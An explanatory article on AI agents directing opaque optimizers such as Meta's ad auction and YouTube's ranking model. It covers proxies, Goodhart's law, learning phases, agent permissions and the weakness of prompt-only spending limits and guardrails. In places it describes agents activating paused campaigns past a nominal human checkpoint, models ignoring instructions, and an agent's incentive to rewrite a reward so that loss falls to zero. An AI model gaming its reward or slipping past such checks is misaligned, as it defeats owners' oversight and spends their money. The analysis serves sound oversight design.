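# Alignment Problems When One AI System Directs Another Opaque Optimizer

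## How one AI system comes to direct another

Some companies now let one AI system direct another. The directing system is a language model agent, a program that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks. The system it directs has learned from data to make one kind of decision repeatedly, such as which ad to show a person who opens Instagram. The agent gives this second system a goal, a budget and some limits. It cannot see how the system works inside, and judges it by the reports it gets back. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it, arises both between the people and the agent and between the agent and the system it directs.

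The *principal* is the person or organization whose goals the *directing agent* should serve, and the *downstream optimizer* is the learned system that carries out the agent's orders. Advertising offers the clearest example, because ad platforms have for years taken short orders from customers (a goal, a budget, a rough audience) and left the rest to software. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the same auction whether a program creates an ad or a person creates it by hand, according to Meta's *Bidding*. What researchers have learned about ad delivery from campaigns that people set up should therefore also hold for campaigns that agents set up, though what they have learned about those people's judgment may not.

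### One order, from the shop to the audience

Suppose a small online shoe shop asks an agent for more sales. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) presents a command-line tool that lets developers and AI agents run Meta campaigns. In its worked example, which closely fits the shop's case, one command creates a campaign with sales as its objective and a daily budget of 50.00 in the account's currency. Another creates an ad set, which holds the audience and the bidding instructions, restricts it to the United States and sets its "optimization goal" to link clicks. Further commands add a picture and some text and switch the campaign from paused to active. From then on, the platform's algorithm, rather than the agent, chooses who sees the ad each time it appears. A week later, the agent can request a report of impressions (the number of times the ad appeared) and conversions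 (purchases or other actions that count as results).

The shop wants sales, but this order sets clicks as the optimization goal. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the platform uses the optimization goal to decide which people get the ad. The campaign objective has no direct effect on the bid. The algorithm will therefore look for people who click, whether or not they buy shoes.

### What the agent does

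*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. Besides the model, an agent has a harness (the instructions and limits it runs under), a set of tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach. To call a tool, the model writes out the name of a command and its settings. Ordinary software then runs the command and returns the result to the model as text for the next round of planning.

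The directing system acts much less often than the system it directs. *OMS* (2025) describes a language model agent that chose keywords for search ads in a real 30-day campaign in the United States, with a daily budget of 4,000 yen. The agent put new keywords live on Tuesdays and Fridays, so in each round it learned from three or four days of results, which it read from the platform's performance table. It then replaced keywords that had drawn no traffic or performed badly, because Google Ads allowed only 50 at a time. Between updates, every search that matched a keyword could trigger an auction, and the agent took no part in these auctions.

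### How the platform chooses who sees an ad

Delivery begins with the people an ad may reach. The advertiser's targeting choices, such as country or age, define an *eligible audience*. When one of these people scrolls toward a spot reserved for advertising, Meta's system gathers the ads that could appear there, narrows them down through several ranking stages and enters the survivors in an auction, as Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that settles the auction:

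total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what a result is worth to the advertiser. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this particular person is to do what the advertiser wants. According to Instagram, the prediction may use the person's activity on and off Meta's services, and the quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether it uses sensationalized language. Timmaraju and colleagues write the same total score as the sum of an advertiser bid, which represents the monetary value of one impression, and a quality bid.

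Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Three ads compete for one opening in one person's feed:

| Ad and desired action | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop, link click | $5 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Game, app install | $4 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Bank, new account | $90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

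The shoe shop wins, although the bank bids eighteen times as much. Now suppose the next person has an estimated click rate of 1.2% for the shoe ad and the other figures stay the same. The shop's total falls to 0.08 and the game wins, even though the shop changed nothing. Over many thousands of such auctions, the predictions shape the audience. If they are higher for one group than for another, the result can be *delivery skew*, a gap between the groups an ad could have reached and the groups the algorithm showed it to. The audience also depends on the optimization goal. If the agent had asked for purchases, the formula would have used the chance of a purchase, and the shop might have lost the auction for the first person and won the one for the second.

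In practice the advertiser seldom chooses the number in the bid column. Under automated bidding the advertiser supplies a budget and perhaps a limit, and the platform bids separately for each person. Meta's *Bid Strategy* sets out the options:

- lowest cost without a cap, which seeks the most results for the budget and gives the advertiser no control over the cost of each;
- a bid cap, which the platform's bids may not exceed;
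- a cost cap, a target for the average cost per result, which Meta tries to meet but does not guarantee;
- a minimum return, for instance $1.50 of purchases for every dollar of spending.

The platform also adjusts the bid during the day so that the budget lasts. After a budget change, it has to relearn the best bid, and results suffer in the meantime. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* therefore advises advertisers to change bids or budgets no more than two or three times a day, and early in the day. An agent could easily revise a budget every few minutes and harm the results it was trying to improve. *AdCoEvo* (2026), a multi-agent system that adjusts budgets and target costs within advertising accounts, sets a fixed limit on how many times each ad's target cost can change per period.

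### How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender, the system that fills a video feed or a home page, does much the same job without the auction. Fast, rough models first retrieve a few hundred candidates from a very large catalog, using signals such as what similar people have watched. Slower, more accurate models then rank these by predicting how the person will respond to each one. Meta similarly describes each of its systems as a combination of several models that find content and estimate how likely it is to interest a given person or draw a response.

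The operator can combine several predictions into one ranking by giving each kind of response a weight and adding up the weighted probabilities. Suppose video A has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share, while video B has a 12% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share. If a click and a share both count as 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.16. If a share counts as 5, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.32, so B ranks first. Whoever sets the weights directs the recommender, and either an engineer or a language model can set them.

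### What the agent can set, what it sees and what stays opaque

On an ad platform, the directing agent has a short list of controls, which are the objective and optimization goal, the budget and schedule, the bid strategy and its caps, the countries and audiences, and the ad's words and pictures. It receives mostly aggregate figures in return. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) lists spending, impressions, click rate and return on ad spend, which a connected agent can split by age, gender and platform. The agent can also order experiments that compare ads or estimate their effect.

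The word *opaque* covers three things that the agent does not see. One is the weights, the learned numbers inside the prediction models. These are private, and even if they were published, nobody could tell just by reading them why one person's estimated click rate is 2% and another's is 1.2%.

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the auction formula, including the advertiser's bid, and that Meta discloses none of these terms to the advertiser. Meta also does not report what it paid to reach each individual. An agent that sees costs rise cannot tell from the report whether competitors bid more, the predictions fell or the quality score dropped.

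Finally, the agent has only a partial view of the audience. The categories in Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns* include estimated age, gender, country and region, but not race or ethnicity. They describe the people the ad reached, but not the eligible people it didn't reach. The regional breakdown is unavailable for actions outside Meta's services, such as a purchase on the shop's own website.

*TextBO* (2025), a method for improving AI-written ads by trial, defines an ad's expected score as an average over the people who see it, whose distribution is unknown and depends on the ad. When the agent rewrites an ad and the click rate rises, the new wording may have been more persuasive, or the platform may have shown the ad to people who click more.

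### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Since the agent cannot observe what the shop really wants, it works with a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that it optimizes in place of the real goal. Clicks are a proxy for sales, and sales are a proxy for profit. Even *AdCoEvo*'s main measure of value rests on predicted conversion probabilities instead of a count of actual purchases. Goodhart's law, which originated in economics, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimize for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes, and each has a plausible counterpart in the shop's campaign:

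- Regressional: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers disappoint. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Some of the shop's keenest clickers will never buy.
- Extremal: hard optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. The people with the very highest click rates may be clicking by accident.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together without one causing the other. Ads shown to loyal customers precede many purchases that would have happened anyway.
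- Adversarial: someone games the proxy, for example with fake clicks.

How much harm follows depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. Suppose goal and discrepancy are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and vary equally. A campaign that scores 10 points above average on the measure will then, on average, be 5 points above average on the goal, so picking the top scorer is still the right choice. But if very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal (technically, if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail), the highest scores come mostly from error, and among them a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's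 law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that how goal and discrepancy depend on each other can be very important. It also suggests that combining several proxies may reduce the problem. How often discrepancies have such thick tails in real applications remains an open empirical question.

### Three sources of failure

The shop's campaign can go wrong because the agent misreads the principal. If the owner asks for "more sales" but means more profit, the agent may run a half-price offer that raises revenue but loses money on every pair. The agent can also understand the owner but write an order that fails to express what the owner wants, as with the link clicks. Anthropic warns that agents, which act with less human oversight than chatbots, have more room to misread what users intend, and says that it trains its Claude models to pause in ambiguous situations instead of assuming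 an answer.

The downstream optimizer may also pursue a different goal from the one it was given. Suppose the agent corrects its mistake and asks for purchases. The auction still rewards total value, which includes a model's estimate of the purchase rate and a quality term that wasn't part of the agent's request. If the estimate is wrong for some group of people, the system will still act on it.

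The third source is the optimizer's owner, which has its own interests. A platform earns money when advertisers spend, and it needs to keep its users. It also writes the auction rules. Instagram says it may make adjustments that affect auction outcomes and prices, and Google's *Auction model* says its Ad Manager service may run limited experiments that discount certain buyers' bids or change their priority.

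These interests need not conflict with the advertiser's. *LangBP* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a large e-commerce platform, where a small language model revised every campaign's bidding strategy hourly and advertisers supplied only a budget and a target return. Compared with the existing system, advertisers' spending rose by 1.86%, the value delivered to them rose by 3.34%, and the share of campaigns that came close to their target return rose by 1.83 percentage points. The platform and advertisers both gained on average, but platform-wide figures cannot show whether some advertisers lost.

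All three failures may look to the agent like the same weak sales figure, but they need different remedies. The agent can clear up a misread instruction by asking the owner, but asking won't help with a bad prediction or a change in the auction rules.

### How this differs from an optimizer inside a trained model

A better-known problem in AI safety research also involves two optimizers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the case where training produces a neural network that itself searches for outputs scoring high on some internal objective. They call the training process the base optimizer and the resulting network a *mesa-optimizer*. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the mesa-optimizer's objective, and an objective that worked well on the training data may lead the network astray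 elsewhere. In their toy example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things instead of doors. They call the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions the outer alignment problem.

Unlike a base optimizer and its mesa-optimizer, the directing agent and the downstream optimizer are separate systems, often belonging to different companies, that communicate through written commands and reports. Engineers built the ad auction to optimize, so there is no doubt that it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues caution that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or subagent, and they generally treat the base optimizer as a simple algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that decides to create another.

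A poor order from the agent still loosely resembles an outer alignment failure, and an optimizer that departs from a good order loosely resembles an inner one. The parallel does not extend to the platform's owner, because a training process has no counterpart to a company that can change the auction rules during a campaign. The two problems also require different evidence. To find a mesa-optimizer's objective, researchers would have to study the inside of a network or its behavior in unfamiliar situations, whereas the shop's first mistake was visible in the order itself, which was set to link clicks.

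## Language models that run advertising accounts

On April 29, 2026, Meta opened its customers' ad accounts to outside AI agents. The product, Meta Ads AI Connectors, combines the command-line tool that created the shoe shop's campaign with a server that Claude, ChatGPT and similar assistants can connect to. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, Meta had never given other companies' AI systems this much access to its advertising system. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to find and use outside tools. The shop's owner can now type "spend less on the ads that aren't selling" into a chat window, and the model chooses and sends the commands.

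### What an agent can do in a Meta account

Meta's *Ads MCP Server* lists seven categories of tools:

- performance reports;
- creating and editing campaigns, ad sets and ads;
- building product catalogs and fixing faults in them;
- checking the quality of the data that the advertiser sends to Meta, such as records of purchases on its website;
- searching Meta's help pages;
- running A/B tests and conversion lift studies;
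- reading the account's activity log.

Agents can also delete campaigns and manage custom audiences, as Levitan and Patel explain. Shortly after the launch, Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude* counted 29 tools. Some return an interpretation along with the figures. One looks for unusual patterns in the results, another compares an ad set with those of similar advertisers, and a third shows which ads are winning auctions and which are reaching too few people. An agent that relies on these tools judges Meta's delivery system partly by Meta's own analysis.

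The agent works through a person's login and, as Loomer warns, inherits all of that person's access. For someone at an agency, this may include several clients' accounts. The login produces a token, a digital key that the agent presents with each command. Meta's *Get started* lists separate token permissions for reading ad data and for managing ads. *The Meta Ads MCP for Claude*, by the marketing agency Elevarus, cautions that a session described as read-only can still make changes if its token includes the management permission. It advises giving each agent its own token with only the permissions its job requires.

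Meta also offers rules that restrict an agent regardless of its user's role. An advertiser can let the agent read results but not change budgets, or can require approval for changes. Developers can now set these rules for many accounts at once. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with tight rules and loosening them as confidence grows.

Afterwards, the owner can use the activity log to check what happened. According to Meta's *Activity logs*, the tool retrieves entries by object, time period, type of event or user, and mirrors the campaign history in Ads Manager, Meta's website for advertisers. Because the agent uses a person's login, its edits may appear under that person's name. In *llms.txt*, a file of guidelines for automated tools, Meta asks agents to give their own name and version in every request and recommends adding the name of the language model, but this depends on the agent's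 developer complying. The log also doesn't record the reasons for changes, so if the agent cuts a budget from $50 to $30, its reasoning is available only if the developer has kept it.

### Access on other platforms

X, the social network, opened a similar server on August 24, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, reported that ten of the 23 tools could change a live account. X's documentation now covers 74 tools. The server always creates campaigns paused, and a campaign spends no money until it is activated. Rijo regards this pause as a human checkpoint, but the agent has a tool that activates campaigns. A person therefore reviews a campaign before it spends money only if the user's instructions or the chat program make the agent stop and ask. Loomer found that new campaigns made through Meta's connector also start paused, and that Claude can activate them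 on request.

Google was more cautious, and its first server, released on October 7, 2025, could only read accounts. On November 2, 2026, a new version added four tools that create assets such as images and links, upload videos and manage labels (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*). Each change requires a trial run and a checksum (a short code that can show whether the final command matches the trial). The server still cannot change budgets, bids, campaigns or keywords. The new tools are on by default, but Google's guide still describes the server as read-only. A company that approved the server because of that description may now have an agent that can make changes.

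Amazon's first server allowed some changes from the start, although news reports often group it with Google's as read-only. PPC Land's *Amazon launches closed beta for AI agent advertising integration* (2025) quotes a sample request from Amazon's documentation that raises a campaign's budget to $500. Administrators could block such changes. By the open beta, agents could create, update and delete campaigns (Despins, 2026, *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*). Amazon also packages common jobs, such as launching a campaign in a new country, as single tools, because agents do not reliably get the best results when they have to piece the steps together themselves.

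*MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) found in November 2026 that TikTok, Microsoft and Snapchat also had official servers and Pinterest had announced one. The same assistant can therefore manage one company's budgets on several platforms, with different powers on each.

### Meta's own AI in the same account

An outside agent may work on a campaign alongside the ad platform's own AI. Meta's AI business assistant in Ads Manager gives advice, helps solve problems and recommends changes. In June 2026, Meta announced a wider set of tools. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes advertisers supplying context and guidance while the platform does the rest. In October, Meta announced an enhanced version of the assistant and more automated ad tools, according to *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*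 (MediaPost, 2026).

Under terms that took effect on October 30, 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for the edits that Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). The shoe shop could be answerable for wording that neither its owner nor its agent wrote. PPC Land reports that when an advertiser asked whether Claude could switch off Meta's AI enhancements, a Meta employee replied that it should be able to. The employee recommended testing the enhancements first, because advertisers who go without them may compete less well in the auction. An agent that follows this advice gives up some control over the ad for a benefit it would have to measure.

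### The learning phase

The same employee also told advertisers to remind their agents about the learning phase. After a substantial change to an ad set's budget, bidding, audience or creative (its words and pictures), Meta's delivery algorithm may start relearning who responds to the ad. This phase typically lasts until the ad set has collected about 50 of the actions it is optimizing for, and results tend to be worse in the meantime. Experienced ad buyers know to leave a new campaign alone for a while, but an agent may not know this unless someone tells it.

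Suppose the shoe shop optimizes for purchases and its ad set gets ten a day, so it needs five days to reach 50. If the agent makes a large edit every three days, the learning phase restarts after every 30 purchases. The ad set could run for a year and record 3,650 purchases without finishing the learning phase.

In general, an ad set that needs N events and gets r of them a day spends N/r days learning. If the agent makes a large edit every T days, the share of time left after learning is

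1 − N/(rT), or zero if T is shorter than N/r.

For the shoe shop, with N = 50 and r = 10, this gives:

| Days between large edits | Days spent learning | Days left after learning | Share of time after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 14 | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | 83% |

The agent can make matters worse by following a sensible instruction. Suppose a sale costs $30 in advertising during the learning phase and $20 afterwards, and the owner has told the agent to change any ad set that costs more than $25 a sale. Every three days the agent finds a cost of $30 and edits the ad set again. Each edit restarts the learning phase, so the cost never falls to $20, as it would have if the agent had waited.

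Learning takes longest for small advertisers. An ad set that gets two purchases a day needs 25 days to finish learning. The shop would face the same delay if it divided its ten daily purchases evenly among five ad sets. Clicks are much more frequent, and an ad set that gets 200 a day would finish in six hours. An agent trying to shorten the learning period therefore has a reason to optimize for clicks, the proxy that already served the shop badly.

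### Two systems on different clocks

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that every large edit resets the count to zero. The same problem can arise outside Meta whenever one adaptive system directs another, because the lower system needs time to settle after each instruction. If the upper system sends new instructions before then, it only gets data on how the lower one behaves while unsettled. For this reason, engineers who place one control loop inside another usually make the inner loop much faster. When a language model directs an ad set, the outer loop is faster, because the model can read a report and write a new instruction in seconds, while the ad set may need a week to settle.

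Late purchases add a second delay, because people often buy days after they see an ad. Suppose an ad set spends $200 a day, and each day's ads eventually produce ten purchases, four on the same day and two on each of the next three days. Three days after an edit, the agent has spent $600. The first day's ads have produced eight purchases, the second day's six and the third day's four. The report shows 18 purchases at about $33 of ad spending each, although the same ads will end up with 30 purchases at $20 each.

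That calculation credits each purchase to the day the ad ran. If the report uses the day of purchase instead, the new version of the ad gets credit for late purchases produced by the old one. In this example, the agent would see 12 such purchases in the first three days, even if the new ad had sold nothing.

The delay also lengthens the learning phase. If purchases count only when they come from ads shown after the edit, the fiftieth purchase comes on the seventh day instead of the fifth. An agent that wants three full days of results after the learning phase must then wait for days eight to ten, plus three more days for late purchases, which makes 13 days between large edits instead of the three it was using. Meta's advice to change bids or budgets no more than two or three times a day doesn't solve this, because it concerns how the platform spreads spending over a single day.

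An agent can still check the account every hour for broken links or rejected ads. It needs the date of the last large edit, which it can get from the activity log if its memory doesn't carry over between sessions.

### Language models as budget planners

An agent that waits long enough for results can still make a bad decision. *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models divide an advertising budget once results are available. Its system plans how much to spend in each period of the day and leaves the individual bids to other software, so its role is much like that of a directing agent.

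An advertiser divides a total budget B among T periods to maximize the total return, where spending b_t in period t returns v_t(b_t). Song and colleagues assume that each extra dollar in a period brings in less than the one before. The best plan then makes the *marginal return*, the return on the last dollar, equal in every period. If the last dollar brings in $1.20 in the morning and $2.00 in the evening, moving one dollar to the evening gains about 80 cents. The team therefore scored plans by how much the marginal returns varied between periods, with less variation being better.

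DARA uses two language models. The first reads a few examples of past budgets and their marginal returns, then writes a plan for the first day. The second adjusts the amounts each day after reading the latest plans and results. Song and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the outputs that score well. The score rewarded keeping marginal returns even, penalized plans that missed the total budget, and gave a bonus for moving money toward periods that had done well. Training of this kind usually penalizes a model for drifting too far from a fixed earlier copy of itself. The team instead replaced that copy with a newer one at intervals, and an interval of 60 training steps worked best.

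The team tested DARA in two simulated settings, one built from the advertising data of a large e-commerce platform and one that used invented return curves. DARA improved on the strongest rival, a planner that also used reinforcement learning, by 10.6% to 12.2% across tests that divided the day into two to ten periods. The team also compared partial versions of the system with the full one. A single language model working from a prompt alone did worst. Reinforcement learning helped it a little, but splitting the task between two models helped much more, even without that training. The full system did best.

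This is direct evidence about language models that control budgets, and it suggests that an ordinary chat model given a few examples is a weak budget planner. A stronger model might need less help. The simulation was easier to manage than a real account in some ways. After each day it gave DARA the marginal return for every period, whereas a Meta report gives only total spending and total results, so an agent would have to estimate the marginal return. A period's marginal return in the simulation also depended only on the amount spent in that period, so a new plan did not trigger a learning phase and no purchases arrived late.

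### What practitioners report

People who use agents on live accounts describe messier problems, though their reports are not controlled tests and many of them sell advertising services or software. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, writes that building an agent people can trust means dealing with confident mistakes, noisy alerts and the delay before conversions appear.

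Random variation in daily sales can trigger frequent false alarms. If an ad set averages ten purchases a day and purchases arrive independently, chance alone will produce seven or fewer on about 22% of days. An agent told to raise the alarm whenever sales fall at least 30% below average would do so more than once a week with nothing wrong. Across 20 such ad sets, it would send four or five false alarms a day. If it also acts on them, it will restart learning in ad sets that were working.

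*Stop opening Meta Ads Manager*, a forum post for advertisers, warns that anyone who doesn't tell Claude about the learning phase will see their cost per sale jump on the first day. It says people who edit campaigns too early get the same result more slowly. The post recommends dividing the work among three agents, including one that researches competitors and audiences and another that makes the edits and stops when it reaches certain decisions.

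Some reports are also favorable, but they are hard to judge. Levitan and Patel quote an advertising software company as saying that its agent found every ad in a 270-ad account in 2.4 seconds and made five recommendations in under five seconds. These figures measure speed, not the quality of the recommendations. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses an industry panel at which an executive from the agency dentsu credited an agent pilot with improving the cost per booking by about 40%. The published account did not include the platform's name, the number of campaigns, or the basis for the comparison. Another panelist, from DIRECTV Advertising, thought the field was too new for clear results.

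### A limit in the prompt and a limit in the software

The owner of the shoe shop can write "never spend more than $1,500 a month" in the agent's instructions. Brinsa regards this instruction as a request, and regards a spending cap set in the platform that buys the ads as a control. Elevarus similarly argues that an instruction works only if the model follows it, and that models sometimes fail to, especially in long sessions, after repeated commands or when a request is ambiguous. Meta's account spending limit applies whatever the model does.

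A model can also break a limit while trying to keep it. According to Meta's *Budgets*, Meta's software takes budgets in the currency's smallest unit, so $50 must be entered as 5,000 cents. If the model converts dollars to cents and the program that sends its command converts the amount again, Meta receives a daily budget of 500,000 cents, or $5,000. The instruction to stay under $1,500 a month would not prevent this, because the model already plans to spend $50 a day. An account limit of $1,500 would stop the ads after about seven hours of even spending.

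The daily budget only loosely limits spending. Meta treats it as an average and may spend up to 25% more on days with better opportunities, so a $50 budget allows $62.50. More importantly, the agent can change the budget. A limit only restrains an agent that lacks permission to raise it, so the owner should check whether the agent can raise the account limit too.

Meta also limits how often anyone can make changes. Porter Metrics' *Meta Ads MCP ban* reports a maximum of four ad-set budget changes an hour and ten spending-limit changes a day, regardless of which program sends them. Four an hour still allows 96 budget changes a day, but the ad set in the earlier example could not tolerate one large change every three days.

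Human approval can fail in the same way as a written budget. Brinsa's test is whether the campaign can go live before the person approves it. A paused campaign on X fails this test if the agent has permission to activate it and is only instructed to wait. A Meta account whose rules require approval should pass. Brinsa adds that the system should ask again if someone makes a material change after approval, and that the reviewer needs to see the proposed change and its expected effect.

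A spending cap limits how much the shop can lose, but it doesn't control what the money buys. The agent could stay within $1,500 and spend all of it on people who click but never buy, or on an ad set that it keeps restarting. The developer can enforce some of the missing limits with ordinary software placed between the agent and the platform. This software could check the shoe shop's activity log and reject any large edit made within 13 days of the last one.

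## YouTube: language models that write the recommender's reward

YouTube has let language models rewrite parts of its own recommendation algorithm, whereas the agent in a Meta ad account has a few controls over another company's. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that edit the code of the model that ranks suggested videos on YouTube's watch page. They can change the ranking model's optimizer (the procedure that adjusts its weights during training), its architecture (how its layers connect) and its reward (the formula that scores what viewers do with a suggestion). Setting the reward is like the shoe shop's choice between clicks and purchases, except that the agent can write a new formula instead of picking from a menu.

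In this case, language model agents directed YouTube's ranking model, the downstream optimizer, and real viewers saw the results. YouTube is the principal and also owns the ranking model. The agents can read the model's code, but they have to train it to see how it behaves.

### Two levels of optimization

Wang and colleagues split the problem into two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training finds the ranking model's weights:

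θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ is the model's weights, D is the logs of past viewing, and Φ is the configuration, which consists of the optimizer, architecture and reward. The loss L_proxy measures how far the model's predictions are from the scores the reward assigns. The trained model estimates how much reward a ranking will produce over time, and YouTube uses these estimates to order the videos.

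At the upper level, the agents choose the configuration:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the *north-star metrics*, the slow, high-level measures that YouTube treats as the real test of success. G(Φ) ≤ C represents limits on the system, such as the cost of training. Software can calculate how a small change in a weight will alter the loss, which makes training efficient. It can't do this for M, so someone has to test the trained model on viewers and wait for the results.

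If the reward counts only clicks, training may fully succeed and still produce a model that fills the page with misleading thumbnails. Engineers used to guard against this by revising the configuration themselves, but YouTube has now handed most of that work to the agents.

### The daily loops and the shared journal

The offline agent starts a new run every day and activates every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or database queries, or score finished candidates. Viewers see none of this. The agent has separate roles for the optimizer, the architecture and the reward, because a single agent with all the code began to make things up once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A typical proposal changes about ten lines in a file of about a thousand. The agent might otherwise propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11, so its prompt includes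 an instruction to produce a set number of bolder ideas.

In its reward role, the agent searches the viewing logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a reward that uses these patterns and trains a ranking model on that reward.

The online agent runs once a day and ranks all the candidates. It trains those that have newly entered the top group and starts an A/B test for each (a randomized comparison of two versions of the system). It keeps collecting results for candidates that stay in the top group and shuts down the tests of those that drop out.

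Both agents read a shared journal of past configurations, their offline scores and any live results, so the offline agent can see when a kind of change that scored well offline has already failed with viewers. Wang and colleagues tested whether the journal helped with optimizer changes, using six runs of 70 ideas for each version of the agent. On a normalized loss, where lower is better, the full agent averaged −0.84 [−1.70, −0.01], and the agent without any history averaged 1.05 [0.94, 1.16]. The agent also did much worse with a smaller Gemini model, averaging 0.85. Without the instruction telling the model that it is an expert engineer, the agent averaged −0.52 [−1.43, 0.38], which is too close to the full agent's result to show that the instruction helped, although Wang and colleagues call it critical.

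The online agent's prompt also contains a *guardrail*, a limit that a change must respect even if it improves other metrics. The published example tells the model to keep an unnamed metric from rising by more than 1%. Like the shoe shop's written budget, this is only an instruction. The offline agent's published prompt omits it, and Wang and colleagues describe no software that would reject a candidate for breaking it, so the remaining protection is the engineer who reviews the results.

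### Why the agents cannot compare rewards by their loss

When the agent changes the optimizer or the architecture, the reward stays fixed, so a lower loss means a better prediction of the same thing. But changing the reward changes what the model has to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on clicks alone will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. A reward that gave every video a score of 1 would bring the loss to zero and teach the model nothing about viewers, but an agent free to minimize loss by rewriting the reward would have a strong incentive to choose it.

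The reward role therefore uses a measure that doesn't depend on the reward's own scale. Wang and colleagues give the example of long-watch correlation, which measures how closely the trained model's predictions match whether people watched for longer than a set time. They also mention correlations with repeat viewing and with retention (whether people come back).

These stand-ins are also proxies, so a good reward could fail this filter before it was tested on viewers. For example, a reward that favors videos viewers would rate highly might rank a two-minute repair guide above a rambling half-hour one, and so score worse on long-watch correlation than a reward that favors long watches.

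Early signals used as stand-ins for retention also predict it only roughly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed about 2 million occasional visitors to a large platform, of whom only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months. They tried to predict who would do so from early behavior, such as how many topics people watched and how soon they returned to the home page. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, their model would rank the pair correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people who initially watched similar amounts, the figure was 57% to 63%. The team still added two of these signals to a recommender's reward, and visits rose in live tests.

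### What the agents achieved

YouTube launched several of the agents' changes on the watch page. The surface-level metric covers the watch page, and the YouTube-level metric covers the whole site. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New reward | +0.05% [+0.02%, +0.08%] | +0.17% [+0.13%, +0.22%] |
| Retuned reward | +0.05% [+0.01%, +0.08%] | +0.21% [+0.13%, +0.29%] |
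| New optimizer | +0.06% [+0.03%, +0.09%] | +0.12% [+0.05%, +0.19%] |
| New architecture | +0.06% [+0.02%, +0.11%] | +0.14% [+0.08%, +0.21%] |
| Refined architecture | −0.02% [−0.05%, +0.01%] | +0.12% [+0.05%, +0.19%] |

Two further launches together made training eight times faster, with no significant change in the YouTube-level metric. On a second part of YouTube, the agents improved the optimizer and the architecture, but Wang and colleagues report no new reward, so the evidence on rewards comes from two launches on one page.

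The new reward multiplies the old formula by a factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site. In the published fragment, the factor starts at 1 and shrinks as an undisclosed quantity grows, until it reaches a floor. If the floor were 0.2, a watch worth 10 points under the old formula could be worth as little as 2. Such a factor might discount a video left playing to someone who has fallen asleep, as it should, but it might also wrongly discount a concert that someone enjoys while cooking.

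The agent produced the retuned reward by adjusting four numbers in an existing formula, using only live results. In two weeks, it found settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had tried and failed to do for several months.

These gains are small, as they usually are on a mature system. If the YouTube-level metric measured time, 0.05% would be less than two seconds an hour. Wang and colleagues compared the gains with those from all launches on the same page over six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level one. The comparison includes only successful changes, so it doesn't show how often either kind of attempt failed.

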